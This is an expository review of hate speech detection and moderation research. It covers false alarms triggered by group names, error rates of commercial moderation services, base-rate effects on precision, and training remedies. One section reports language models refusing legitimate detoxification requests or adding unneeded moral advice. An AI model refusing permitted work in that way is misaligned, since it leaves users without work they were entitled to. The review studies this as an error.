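With the gap-filling prompt, Mixtral flagged practically every tweet. GPT-3.5 was much more balanced, although it still made both kinds of error.

The researchers attribute the false alarms to mentions of sensitive groups and topics. One example is a news headline about vandals who targeted the home of Black women. The headline reports hostility without expressing any. The researchers also point out that the models raised fewer false alarms on ToxiGen, whose harmless sentences rarely combine a group with a sensitive topic.

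This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the group names in the same sentences. The prompt also had a large effect. When Mixtral had to choose between "A" and "B", it flagged every text from SBIC, but in ToxiGen it caught only 16% of the hateful texts and raised no false alarms. A fixed sensitivity to group names cannot easily explain this difference, because both datasets contain many hateful texts about named groups. The study is therefore good evidence that these models flagged too many texts in two of the datasets, but weaker evidence that group names were the reason.

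### Disagreement between moderation systems

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) used templates to vary the group name. They combined 125 groups with 55 hateful phrases and optional calls to action to make 958,500 hateful sentences, then added almost 380,000 positive and neutral ones. They scored the sentences with moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models, and Perspective. The prompts for the general models did not define hate speech.

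The average score for the hateful sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's service. The systems also scored attacks on the same group differently. Sentences attacking "woke people", for example, averaged 0.42 on OpenAI's service and 0.94 on Mistral's.

These gaps overstate how often the systems would make different decisions, because the same score means different things on each system. Judging from the results, Mistral's service flags texts that score above about 0.63 and OpenAI's flags those above about 0.40. Only OpenAI's would flag a text that scored 0.5 on both, while a large gap in scores may make no difference to the label. Some of the disagreement concerns groups that no common definition of hate speech treats as protected, such as animal rights activists.

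The systems agreed most closely when the sentence contained a severe slur. For three of the slurs, the standard deviation between the systems' average scores was 0.09 to 0.12, while for 98 of the 125 groups it was above 0.2. This doesn't prove that the scores depended on the slurs, since these sentences were hateful in other ways too.

The positive sentences are more informative because they separate the effect of the group name from that of the hostile phrase. Those without slurs averaged below 0.02 on most systems and about 0.1 on Mistral's service and Perspective. Perspective gave positive sentences about "stupid people" an average of 0.60, probably because of the word "stupid". Mistral's service gave more than 0.99 to praise of white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave about 0.02 and 0.03, respectively.

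Fasching and Lelkes count the high scores for praise of the Klan as false alarms, but ElSherief and colleagues treat praise of a hate group as a form of implicit hate. On that view, OpenAI's service missed hateful sentences because their wording was positive.

The systems disagreed even more about sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average scores between 0.86 and nearly 1.00, while OpenAI's service gave averages between 0.02 and 0.14. Neither system is clearly wrong, because the sentence does not show whether the speaker is reclaiming the slur.

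The study therefore shows that the choice of system matters, but it doesn't show which system is most accurate. The Annenberg School for Communication, where the two researchers work, says they are extending the project by comparing the scores with human judgements. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) argue in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* that differences between models reflect companies' whole approach to deploying censorship, not just safety training.

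### Both errors on the same texts

To tell whether a model reads past keywords, researchers need to count misses and false alarms on the same texts. The main SoftHateBench test counts only misses. The 2024 study of over-sensitivity and two studies from 2026 count both.

HateBench is a set of 7,838 texts about 34 groups, written by six older language models and labelled by people. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended the original experiments, and also compared GPT-5-mini's labels for the texts with the human ones. The table compares the result with the original score of TweetHate, a smaller classifier trained on tweets. The error rates are calculated from the published figures.

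| Classifier | Accuracy | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 86.6% | 8% | 18% |
| TweetHate | 86.6% | 19% | 8% |

The two classifiers had the same accuracy but tended to err in opposite directions. GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 748 harmless texts and labelled 270 hateful ones harmless. On SoftHateBench, the same model missed about half of the vaguest hateful texts and flagged only about 5% of the harmless ones. So whether it is too strict or too lenient depends on the texts, and perhaps on the prompt, which differed between the studies.

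Some of GPT-5-mini's apparent false alarms may come from confusing text. It disagreed with the human labels on 29% of the texts by OPT, an early model that often wrote incoherently, but on only 6% of those by GPT-3.5. Some harmless texts in the researchers' new dataset contain profanity, which they warn classifiers may mistake for hate. They do not report how many of GPT-5-mini's errors involved profanity or group names.

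Becker and colleagues also found many false alarms on harmless texts about gay people, including one in which the speaker was glad to be gay. They report that Perspective flagged 87 hateful and 508 harmless texts about this group. Those numbers cannot be right as described, because the design produced at most 486 texts per group. The problem also disappeared on the original HateBench texts, and the researchers suspect their choice of thresholds caused it. Flagging the text about being glad to be gay was a clear error, but the count doesn't reliably show how common such errors are.

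*PersonaHate* tested several models on 14,385 posts from Twitter and Gab that people had labelled hateful or normal. The shares of harmless posts below are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Classifier | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 89% | 26% |
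| OpenAI's moderation service | 76% | 22% |

The general models missed very little hate speech, but they flagged between 29% and 47% of the harmless posts. The researchers had removed posts labelled offensive, so ordinary rudeness should account for few of these errors. The posts come from HateXplain, which contains many group names. These names could explain some of the false alarms, but the study does not break down these errors. Some of the human labels may also be wrong. None of these collections is a random sample of posts. The next section discusses tests of GPT-5.1 on a representative sample of tweets.

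### Newer models and newer topics

*PersonaHate* also tests some later models, but reports only their accuracy and F1, which don't separate false alarms from missed hate. Averaged over four datasets, F1 was 78.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, 78.0 for DeepSeek V4-Flash and 73.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 81.1 for the older Llama 3.1 70B. A small RoBERTa model trained on 13 hate speech datasets scored 78.5, although its training data may have included some of the test posts.

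These averages don't show how much scores vary between datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 of any model on HateXplain (87.5), but scored only 48.0 on a collection of posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. That collection rates hatefulness on a continuous scale, which the researchers had to convert into two labels, so the low score could reflect where they set the cutoff as much as any weakness in the model.

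The study also tested the models on six topics that became prominent after many older datasets appeared. The table shows F1 for three models.

| Topic | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Asian hate | 82 | 86 | 83 |
| Russia and Ukraine | 72 | 82 | 74 |
| Age | 41 | 52 | 10 |
| Vaccines | 35 | 55 | 16 |
| Masks | 30 | 39 | 14 |
| Attack on the US Capitol | 27 | 58 | 3 |

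The researchers attribute the low scores to misses and to the difficulty of recognising new kinds of hate, but the definition in the prompt could also explain them. All three models did well on the two topics that concern ethnicity or national origin. The researchers' labelling prompt does not mention age, and it does not count vaccination or mask-wearing as protected traits. If they used the same prompt here, the models may have labelled many posts about age, vaccination and masks as not hateful because they followed the definition. A newer model could then score lower than an older one because it followed the definition more closely.

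### Refusals triggered by hateful wording

Hateful wording can also stop a model from doing a legitimate task. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, January 2026) tested nine models on detoxifying posts, which means removing the abuse while keeping the rest of the meaning. On three English datasets, the models refused between about 3% and 32% of the requests. These figures include answers in which the model did the rewrite but added unnecessary moral advice.

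Refusals were most common on HateXplain, where Mixtral refused 32.5% of the requests. Im and colleagues suggest that the dataset's many group names made the posts seem more dangerous. They also compared each target type's share of the refused posts with its share of all posts. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender and sex. These ratios do not isolate the effect of the names, since posts about nationality may also have been more abusive.

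Swearing seems to have mattered less. Only about 20% of the refused HateXplain posts contained swear words, so most refusals there must have had another cause. On most datasets and models, the refused posts had higher toxicity scores than the average post. The researchers conclude that the models react to hostile meaning more than to swearing. But the scores came from a RoBERTa classifier that may also respond to slurs and group names, so they are not a reliable measure of meaning.

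Every post in this experiment was toxic, so a refusal is not a false alarm in the usual sense. The model may have correctly detected the abuse but not the user's intent to remove it. Classifiers make a similar error with counter-speech.

Refusals can also leave a moderation program without a label. Fasching and Lelkes report that Mistral Large often declined to score sentences containing slurs, and ChatGPT gave no label for some harmless Arabic profanity in 2023. A platform that treats missing labels as harmless will let through hateful posts that contain slurs, while one that treats them as hateful will remove posts that quote or reclaim slurs.

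## Errors in deployed moderation

Most of the results above come from sentences that researchers wrote or posts that they selected, so they reveal little about how often moderation goes wrong in ordinary use. Two studies are closer to ordinary use. Hartmann and colleagues tested services that websites can rent to screen comments. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) examined random samples of tweets from a single day.

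### Five services on four datasets

Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, and OpenAI's service is ChatGPT's hate speech filter. The researchers ran their main tests in March and April 2024 and repeated them in June and July, with consistent results.

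Three of the four datasets were HateXplain, SBIC and ToxiGen. The fourth, Civil Comments, consists of longer comments and comes from Jigsaw, the Google unit that makes Perspective. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of harmless texts the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts it missed.

| Service | HateXplain | Civil Comments | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
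| Amazon | 44% / 20% | 8% / 8% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 77% / 4% | 58% / 2% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 61% / 10% | 20% / 28% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 41% / 9% | 17% / 26% | 9% / 53% | 6% / about 54% |
| Perspective | 42% / 21% | 3% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

The published miss rate of 33.2% for OpenAI's moderation service on ToxiGen is inconsistent with its published accuracy of 70.3%. In a set with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, that accuracy and a false positive rate of 5.6% imply that the service missed about 54% of the hateful texts. The published F1 score is also consistent with the higher miss rate, so the table uses that figure.

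On HateXplain, the services flagged between 41% and 77% of the harmless posts. On ToxiGen, every service except Google's missed more than half of the hateful texts, and Perspective missed 75.4% while flagging hardly any harmless ones. HateXplain contains many group names, while nearly all of ToxiGen's sentences lack slurs and swear words. A classifier that depends on such words would produce this pattern of errors. Labelling could also contribute, because the datasets define hate differently and some of ToxiGen's labels are doubtful.

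Each service scores text in several categories, such as insults, threats or profanity. The researchers selected the categories that best matched each dataset and used the highest score among them, which may have increased the false alarms. A website that used only a service's hate category would probably get fewer false alarms but miss more hate speech.

### Scores and thresholds

A customer could reduce some of the errors by choosing a different threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective's AUC was 0.83, so it usually ranked hateful texts above harmless ones, and its high miss rate was partly due to where the threshold was set. A lower threshold would have caught more hateful texts but also caused more false alarms. Google's AUC on HateXplain was only 0.52, barely better than chance, so no threshold would have helped much.

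Perspective's documentation gives advice on choosing thresholds, but Hartmann and colleagues found that most of the other services leave the decision to the customer. Google tells customers not to depend on its scores for accuracy and disclaims responsibility for how businesses use them.

A company's own tests could also lead customers to expect too much. Jigsaw reports AUC scores of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on its own test data. In the audit, Perspective scored 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets. Research classifiers show a similar drop when tested on data from outside the dataset they were trained on.

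### Which words moved the scores

Hartmann and colleagues measured the effect of group names by swapping them in otherwise identical sentences. They paired 34 words for marginalised groups with words for a dominant group, such as "gay" with "straight" or "Muslim" with "Christian", and used 25,738 sentence pairs from short templates and 9,190 from HateXplain.

Most names for marginalised groups raised the score more than names for dominant groups. The average difference was 0.24 for "gay", but only 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. Names for Latino people were an exception and usually scored slightly lower than the corresponding words for white people. The differences were generally larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, probably because hateful sentences already score close to the maximum. Scores from OpenAI's service changed least when the names were swapped. Amazon's service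 had the largest differences, for words about Muslims and Jews, but these disappeared in hateful sentences.

Google's moderation service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jews. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless ones. It also raised many false alarms on texts about Muslims, even though swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" had no large effect on its scores. The researchers suspect that related words such as "Islam" caused the false alarms. Alternatively, the service may react to religion in general. "Christians" was among the words that contributed most to its false alarms on HateXplain, and swapping one word for another cannot reveal a problem that affects both.

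In one template, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 on average across the five services, "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36, and "Being male is fun" scored 0.18. The first two scores differ by only 0.06, but both are high for such a harmless remark.

The researchers also calculated Shapley values for the words in texts that the services had misclassified, and found that group names often pushed harmless texts over the threshold. For OpenAI's false alarms on ToxiGen, the five words with the largest effect were "gay", "kill", "Chinese", "Muslim" and "Christians". Of the 50 groups of similar words that contributed most to Google's false alarms, 26 were group names.

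Some of the words that lowered scores most in the missed texts were positive. "Lucky" was among the top five for OpenAI, Google and Perspective on ToxiGen, "health" for OpenAI and Microsoft, and "brave" for Amazon. This is better evidence that positive words cause misses than the examples in earlier studies, because it comes from measured changes in the score.

The evidence is still not very strong. The same lists include "between", "steel" and "chapter", which have no obvious connection with goodwill, so some words may be there because of a few unusual sentences. The researchers also analysed only errors. They did not check whether "lucky" lowered the scores of hateful texts that the services caught, so the results do not show how often a positive word causes a service to miss a hateful text.

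### Sorting the errors by hand

Hartmann and colleagues then read a 5% sample of the errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain (928 false alarms and 1,086 misses) and gave each one a likely cause. The table shows the main causes as shares of each service's errors.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | | |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
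| Description of a hateful topic or event | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Harmless use of a slur | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed language | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Dialect | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Harmless profanity | 2% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Hateful after all | 3% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 13% |
| Unsure | 10% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 11% |
| **Misses** | | | | | |
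| Implicit hate | 23% | 24% | 28% | 19% | 24% |
| Descriptive statement | 21% | 19% | 22% | 15% | 20% |
| Indirect reference to the group | 15% | 8% | 9% | 12% | 8% |
| Positive wording | 4% | 9% | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| Harmless after all | 12% | 11% | 7% | 12% | 11% |
| Unsure | 13% | 18% | 12% | 18% | 12% |

Neutral mentions of groups and descriptions of hateful topics together made up more than half of Google's false alarms and over a third of Amazon's and Microsoft's. Profanity accounted for at most 6% of any service's false alarms. Positive wording seems to be a minor cause of misses, explaining fewer than one in ten.

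These shares depend on what the datasets contain. Classifiers do very badly on counter-speech in HateCheck, yet it made up less than a tenth of the false alarms here, perhaps because it is uncommon in these datasets. The shares also cannot independently confirm the Shapley results, because the two reviewers looked at the Shapley values when deciding the cause of each error. For example, if a group name was the only highlighted word in a neutral sentence, they recorded it as the cause.

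The reviewers disagreed with the datasets' labels or were unsure in a substantial minority of cases, including 23% of the false alarms and 30% of the misses recorded for OpenAI. The true error rates may therefore be lower than the published ones, although the reviewers could have overlooked hateful meanings.

### The services since 2024

The audit describes the services as they were in 2024, and some have changed or will soon close. Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, a month before the audit began, and will retire it on 15 March 2027. The audit did not cover its replacement, Azure AI Content Safety.

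OpenAI's current moderation model, described in its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), is newer than the one audited, and the date in its name is later than the audit's last queries. Amazon still documents its toxicity detection in AWS's *DetectToxicContent*. It closed three other Comprehend features to new customers in 2026, but this does not affect the remaining features, according to AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*.

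The error rates are therefore poor estimates for anyone choosing a service now. They are more useful as a record of what websites were using and of errors a buyer should test for in a replacement.

### One day of tweets

All four datasets in the audit contain a far higher proportion of hate than a platform does. To study moderation under real conditions, Tonneau and colleagues used all 375 million public tweets and retweets from 24 hours in September 2022. They drew 540,000 original tweets in twelve samples, one for each of eight languages and four countries where most users tweet in English. Each sample had 30,000 random tweets and 15,000 selected with a preference for those that had quickly attracted likes, replies or shares.

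Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's policy at the time. The lead researcher then checked every tweet that any of them had labelled hateful. Chance-corrected agreement between annotators was moderate, at 0.50. The labels are available as the HateDay dataset.

In the random samples for the eight languages, 706 of 240,000 tweets (0.29%) were hateful. The share ranged from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. The earlier HateDay paper reported an average of 0.7% for tweets from the same day, but that average also included the four countries, and differences in definition may explain part of the gap. Even at 0.29%, there would be about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in these languages. Someone who read 200 tweets a day would see a hateful one about every two days.

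### What Twitter removed

Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online. About 20% of the hateful tweets were gone, compared with 56% of scams and 50% of adult content. The 20% includes tweets that users deleted themselves. Only 8.6% of the hateful tweets had disappeared because Twitter suspended the account. Twitter suspended 8.4% of users who had posted hate, almost the same rate as for other users (8.2%).

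About 20% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, whether or not they were openly violent, which suggests that Twitter was not mainly removing tweets with violent wording. The sample included only 60 violent hateful tweets, so the study could have missed a difference of up to about 15 percentage points. The five months also include the change of ownership in October 2022, but the researchers attribute most of the result to the earlier moderation team, because even very clear cases stayed up during that team's last month.

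Twitter therefore missed much more hate than the limits of detection technology can explain, since even a word list can find some violent hate. The study does not show how many harmless tweets Twitter removed by mistake. Enforcement was also low at Facebook, which removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021, according to leaked documents cited by Tonneau and colleagues.

### Searching for calls to kill

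A word list also produces false alarms on the most violent phrases. Tonneau and colleagues searched the full day's tweets for nine phrases in English, French, German and Spanish that openly called for killing members of a racial or religious group. They chose these phrases because they seemed unambiguous. They read all 90 matches and found that only 5 were hateful.

A rule that removed every match would have had a precision of about 6%. The other 85 tweets presumably quoted, reported or condemned such calls, much like the counter-speech in HateCheck. Few people write these phrases sincerely, so even a small number of tweets discussing them can outnumber the real threats.

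The precision may be somewhat misleading. Collection began about ten minutes after each tweet appeared, so Twitter could already have removed some sincere threats. The collection also includes retweets, so several matches may be copies of one tweet. Still, the researchers designed the search to find only clear violations, and most of the tweets it found were not clear violations.

### Classifiers on random tweets

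The researchers next tested the most popular open classifiers for each language, along with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. Perspective did best in all eight languages. Its average precision ranged from 0.02 in Turkish to 0.31 in French, and was 0.11 in English.

These numbers are low, but a program that scored tweets at random would have an average precision about equal to the share of hateful tweets. In English that share is 0.19%, so Perspective did more than 50 times better than chance. In Turkish it did only about four times better.

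No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language.

Offensive tweets that did not attack a protected group were the largest source of false alarms. On average, they made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets. Other false alarms quoted or mentioned hate, or depended on context the classifier did not have. Some false alarms were unavoidable because several languages had too few hateful tweets to fill the top 0.5%. Even a perfect ranking could have filled only about 56% of it with hate on average, though the rest did not have to include so many offensive tweets.

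OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had high recall but very low precision. The researchers tried to prevent the most common false alarm by telling the model to label merely offensive, political or profane posts as not hateful. But other parts of the prompt may have encouraged false alarms by counting subtle or implicit negativity towards a group as hate and by listing traits such as age, disability and caste. The annotators looked for direct attacks and incitement to violence, and their definition did not list those traits. Some apparent false alarms may therefore be posts that fitted the prompt but not Twitter's policy. The model also had to answer with a single digit, without first writing out its reasoning. Using a narrower prompt, letting the model reason first or choosing a newer model might give better results.

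### Why rare hate makes most flags wrong

Precision falls when hate is rare, and at 0.29% the effect is extreme. It can be calculated from three numbers:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hateful tweets (its recall) and flags 5% of the others (its false positive rate). In a million tweets with 0.29% hate, 2,900 are hateful and 997,100 are not. The classifier flags 2,610 hateful tweets and 49,855 others, so its precision is 2,610 / 52,465, or about 5%, which means about 19 of every 20 flags are wrong.

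The same classifier would have a precision of about 95% on a test set in which half of the posts were hateful.

The next table keeps recall at 90% and lowers the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Flags per million tweets | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52,465 | 5% |
| 1% | 12,581 | 21% |
| 0.26% | about 5,200 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 3,607 | 72% |

For half of its flags to be correct, the classifier could flag only about one harmless tweet in 380. Even a model that labelled 95% of both the hateful and the harmless sentences in HateCheck correctly would have a precision of only about 5% on these tweets if its error rates stayed the same. Its error rates would probably improve, since most tweets are much easier to recognise as harmless than HateCheck's sentences, but they would have to improve a great deal for half of its flags to be correct.

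Keyword sensitivity matters more when hateful tweets are this rare. If swear words or group names trigger false alarms on 2% of harmless tweets, those alone add up to nearly 20,000 false alarms per million tweets, about seven times the number of hateful tweets.

### Choosing a threshold for each action

A platform can use different score thresholds for different actions. It can automatically remove only posts with very high scores, send posts with lower scores to a moderator, and leave the rest alone. It can also respond to a doubtful post with something milder than removal, such as adding a warning label or not recommending the post. Hartmann and colleagues describe several such arrangements and note that Jigsaw advises against letting Perspective remove comments without human oversight.

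The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does. If the system deletes every post it flags, a precision of 5% is unacceptable. If it only sends flagged posts to a moderator, the same precision may be good enough, because the moderator can clear the harmless ones. The threshold then depends on how many posts the moderators have time to read.

### Ranking posts for human review

For this purpose, a classifier only needs to give most hateful posts higher scores than most harmless ones, without having to classify every post correctly. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores.

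In a million tweets, the top-ranked 3.2% is 32,000 tweets, of which about 1,450, or one in every 22, would be hateful. A moderator reading random tweets would find one in every 345 and would have to read half a million to find the same number. The ranking therefore reduces the work by a factor of about 16, although more than 95% of the tweets in the queue are still not hateful.

A classifier that relies heavily on keywords can still be useful for ranking tweets for moderators to review. Most tweets contain no slurs, group names or hostile phrases, so the classifier can rank nearly all of these low enough for moderators to skip. Moderators spend time on the insults and quotations it ranks too highly, but they can leave those posts up.

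Human review is much less help with hate that the classifier misses, because a politely worded stereotype with a low score never reaches a moderator. The researchers do not report what kinds of hate were in the lower-ranked half, but results on implicit hate suggest that polite or indirect posts would often rank there. User reports could bring some of these posts to a moderator's attention.

### How many moderators it would take

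The number of posts that moderators can read in a day is

posts per day = M × r × h / k

where M is the number of moderators, r is the number of posts each one reads per hour, h is the hours in a working day and k is the number of people who read each post. Tonneau and colleagues assumed 100 posts an hour, eight hours a day and three readers for each post. A thousand moderators could then review about 267,000 tweets a day, roughly half a percent of the English tweets that people posted on the day of the study.

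Because so few posts can be reviewed, it makes sense to start with those that many people will see. The researchers simulated a review queue that ranked tweets by both their hate score and the attention they had received in their first ten minutes. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets had received no likes, replies or shares by then, while the most popular 11% had received 80% of the total.

They estimated that the moderators Twitter reported having in 2023 could have prevented about 25% of engagement with hate, on average across six languages. The benefit was close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Preventing 80% of the engagement in all eight languages would have cost 7.9% of the company's 2021 revenue, or about $400 million a year. Doing so for English alone would have cost 1.3%, or about $66 million. Reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets, popular or not, would have cost about twice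 as much as preventing 80% of the engagement.

The simulation probably overstates how much a queue could achieve, because it used engagement in the first ten minutes both to rank the tweets and to measure the harm prevented. A real moderator who waited ten minutes could not prevent the engagement during that time. The method works only to the extent that early engagement predicts later engagement. It also assumes that moderators recognise all the hate they review and act on it quickly. The annotators in the study were trained native speakers and often disagreed, so moderators working quickly would also make mistakes.

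The researchers assumed three readers for every tweet, which they consider more than platforms normally use. With one reader, preventing 80% of engagement in all eight languages would cost less, at 2.6% of revenue, but nobody would be there to notice a moderator's mistake.

Moderators may also trust the classifier too much, a risk known as automation bias. Hartmann and colleagues warn of this especially with a service that flags as many harmless posts as Google's did. A moderator who sees a high score next to a reclaimed slur may approve the post's removal without considering who wrote it, so human review fails to correct the classifier's error.

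Platforms have nevertheless been moving towards less human review. Tonneau and colleagues cite a 2024 news report that TikTok was cutting hundreds of jobs as it shifted towards AI moderation. They expect such changes to leave more hate online and remove more legitimate posts. In the base-rate calculation, a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate removes about 19 harmless posts for every hateful one if nobody checks its flags. Raising the threshold protects more harmless posts but leaves more hate online, so a platform would have trouble avoiding both errors.

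## Ways to reduce reliance on keywords

Moving a classifier's threshold trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, developers have to change how the classifier ranks posts, by changing the posts it is trained on, its training objective, or the information it receives with each post. Most of the experiments on training used BERT or similar models, so their results come from an older generation of classifiers.

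### Adding harmless sentences with group names

Dixon and colleagues attributed false alarms such as the one on "I am a gay man" to a shortage of harmless training comments with group names, so they added some. For each affected name, they added enough text from Wikipedia articles to lower the toxic share of comments with that name to the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tended to be short. They assumed that the article text was harmless, and a check of 1,000 samples confirmed this for 99.5% of them.

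In a dataset where 10% of the comments are toxic, a group name might appear in 100 comments, 60 of them toxic. Adding 500 harmless sentences with the name lowers its toxic share to 60 in 600, or 10%. A logistic regression model with the name as its only feature would score comments containing it 0.60 before the change and 0.10 after, about the same as all other comments.

The researchers added only 4,620 samples to 127,820 comments. They then used template sentences to measure how far the error rates for each group name differed from the overall rates, and summed the differences. The sum fell from 74.1 to 52.9 for false positives and from 36.7 to 30.7 for false negatives. These sums are too large for a single model, so they presumably cover all ten training runs. If so, the average gap in the false positive rate fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10. Adding the same amount of randomly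 chosen Wikipedia text did not help, so the improvement came from the group names rather than the extra data.

The sums measure how evenly errors fall across groups, not how common the errors are. A model that flagged every harmless sentence about every group would have no gap. However, the model also became slightly better at ranking toxic template sentences above harmless ones, with AUC rising from 0.952 to 0.960.

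A similar remedy failed for a misogyny classifier included in a comparison in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022). After its developers added harmless tweets from another collection, its AUC on template sentences stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, and its F1 on ordinary test tweets fell from 72 to 69. The remedy also doesn't help a group whose name the developers overlook.

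### Writing examples that fool the current model

Another approach is to find a model's mistakes and train it on them. *Learning from the Worst* did this over four rounds, starting with a RoBERTa model trained on 11 existing datasets totaling 468,928 entries. In each round, 20 trained annotators wrote hateful and harmless texts, trying to make the model mislabel them, and the researchers then retrained the model on the new texts. From the second round, half of the entries were edited versions of others, changed just enough to reverse the label. The four rounds produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

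The table shows how often the current model mislabelled the entries in each round.

| Round | Harmless entries wrongly flagged | Hateful entries missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 49% |
| 2 | 39% | 30% |
| 3 | 21% | 35% |
| 4 | 24% | 32% |

(The study's text gives the two first-round figures the other way round, but only this order fits the overall error rate of 54.7%.)

False alarms and misses both became less common, even though the annotators were getting better at fooling the model. False alarms fell more. In the later rounds, the model still missed nearly half or more of the implicit hate, but less than a fifth of the threats.

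On HateCheck, accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last, which correctly labelled 95% of the hateful sentences and 93% of the harmless ones. But after one round of retraining on new data, the model correctly labelled 91% of the hateful sentences and only 67% of the harmless ones, a smaller share of the harmless sentences than before the retraining.

HateCheck is a favourable test for this model. In the second round, the researchers gave annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and HateCheck tests many of the same ones. Twenty-one entries also match HateCheck sentences except for capitalisation and punctuation. These matches are too few to explain the result, but the overlap in weaknesses could explain a good part of it.

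A model trained on this dataset caught nearly all the abuse in the short tweets of Wiegand and colleagues' 2022 test, but it also flagged most of the other sentences because the annotators had written few harmless examples that say something negative about a group. Writing examples by hand fixes the weaknesses that the writers think of but can leave others in place.

Models can also learn the habits of particular writers. In the second round, performance dropped substantially when the researchers tested the model on texts by annotators whose work it had not seen. They therefore kept some annotators' work out of the training data and used it for about half of each test set. They also banned fill-in-the-gap sentences, which had become too easy.

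### Minimally edited pairs

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, studied the edited entries separately. The idea behind them is that if two texts are almost identical but have different labels, the model has to learn from the part that differs. What it learns therefore depends on which words the editor changed:

| Hateful | Harmless | What differs |
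|---|---|---|
| "I hate [group]." | "I adore [group]." | The verb |
| "[Group] ruin everything." | "Wasps ruin everything." | The group name |

In the first pair, the group name appears on both sides, so it does not help predict the label. In the second pair, the name is the only clue to the label, and a model trained on many such pairs will learn to treat it as a sign of hate.

The researchers trained one version of BERT on original texts alone and another on a mixture of original and edited texts. They tested both versions on HateCheck and on tweets from other datasets that contained group names or gendered words.

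| Test | False alarms, original texts | False alarms, with edits | Misses, original texts | Misses, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck sentences about women | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |

The edits reduced misses in every test but increased false alarms in three of the four. With logistic regression, misses fell and false alarms rose in all four tests. The classifiers did not simply flag more of everything, since BERT's balanced accuracy on the hate speech tweets rose from 60% to 66.5%.

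That tradeoff may still be a bad one for a platform. If 1% of a million tweets with group names are hateful and the error rates in the first row hold, the edits would prevent 2,000 misses and cause about 69,000 more false alarms.

The exception is hate speech on HateCheck, where both errors fell sharply. Sen and colleagues point out that 55% of the hate speech edits changed emotional words, as in the first pair above, and that the model had learned to label sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as not hateful. The edits also came from *Learning from the Worst*, so they share its overlap with HateCheck. The results on tweets are probably a better guide to performance on real posts.

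A further problem was that the sexism data included sexist tweets edited to be harmless, but no harmless tweets edited to be sexist. When an editor made a tweet harmless by removing the word "women", only the sexist version still contained the word.

When the researchers compared types of edit, changes to group names or gendered words tended to cause the most false alarms. For hate speech, mixing these equally with more general edits, such as adding a negation, reduced the false alarms without lowering F1. Developers who use edited pairs should therefore check that each group name appears about equally often in the hateful and non-hateful texts.

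### Penalising the influence of listed words

Developers can also leave the data as they are and change the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Kennedy and colleagues added a penalty for relying on group names:

total loss = classification loss + α × Σ φ(w)²

The sum covers every word w in the post that is on a list of group names. φ(w) is the word's attribution, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring the attribution penalizes the model whether a name raises or lowers the score.

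Suppose a model could learn to flag "[Group] are parasites" in either of two ways. The numbers are invented, and α is 0.1.

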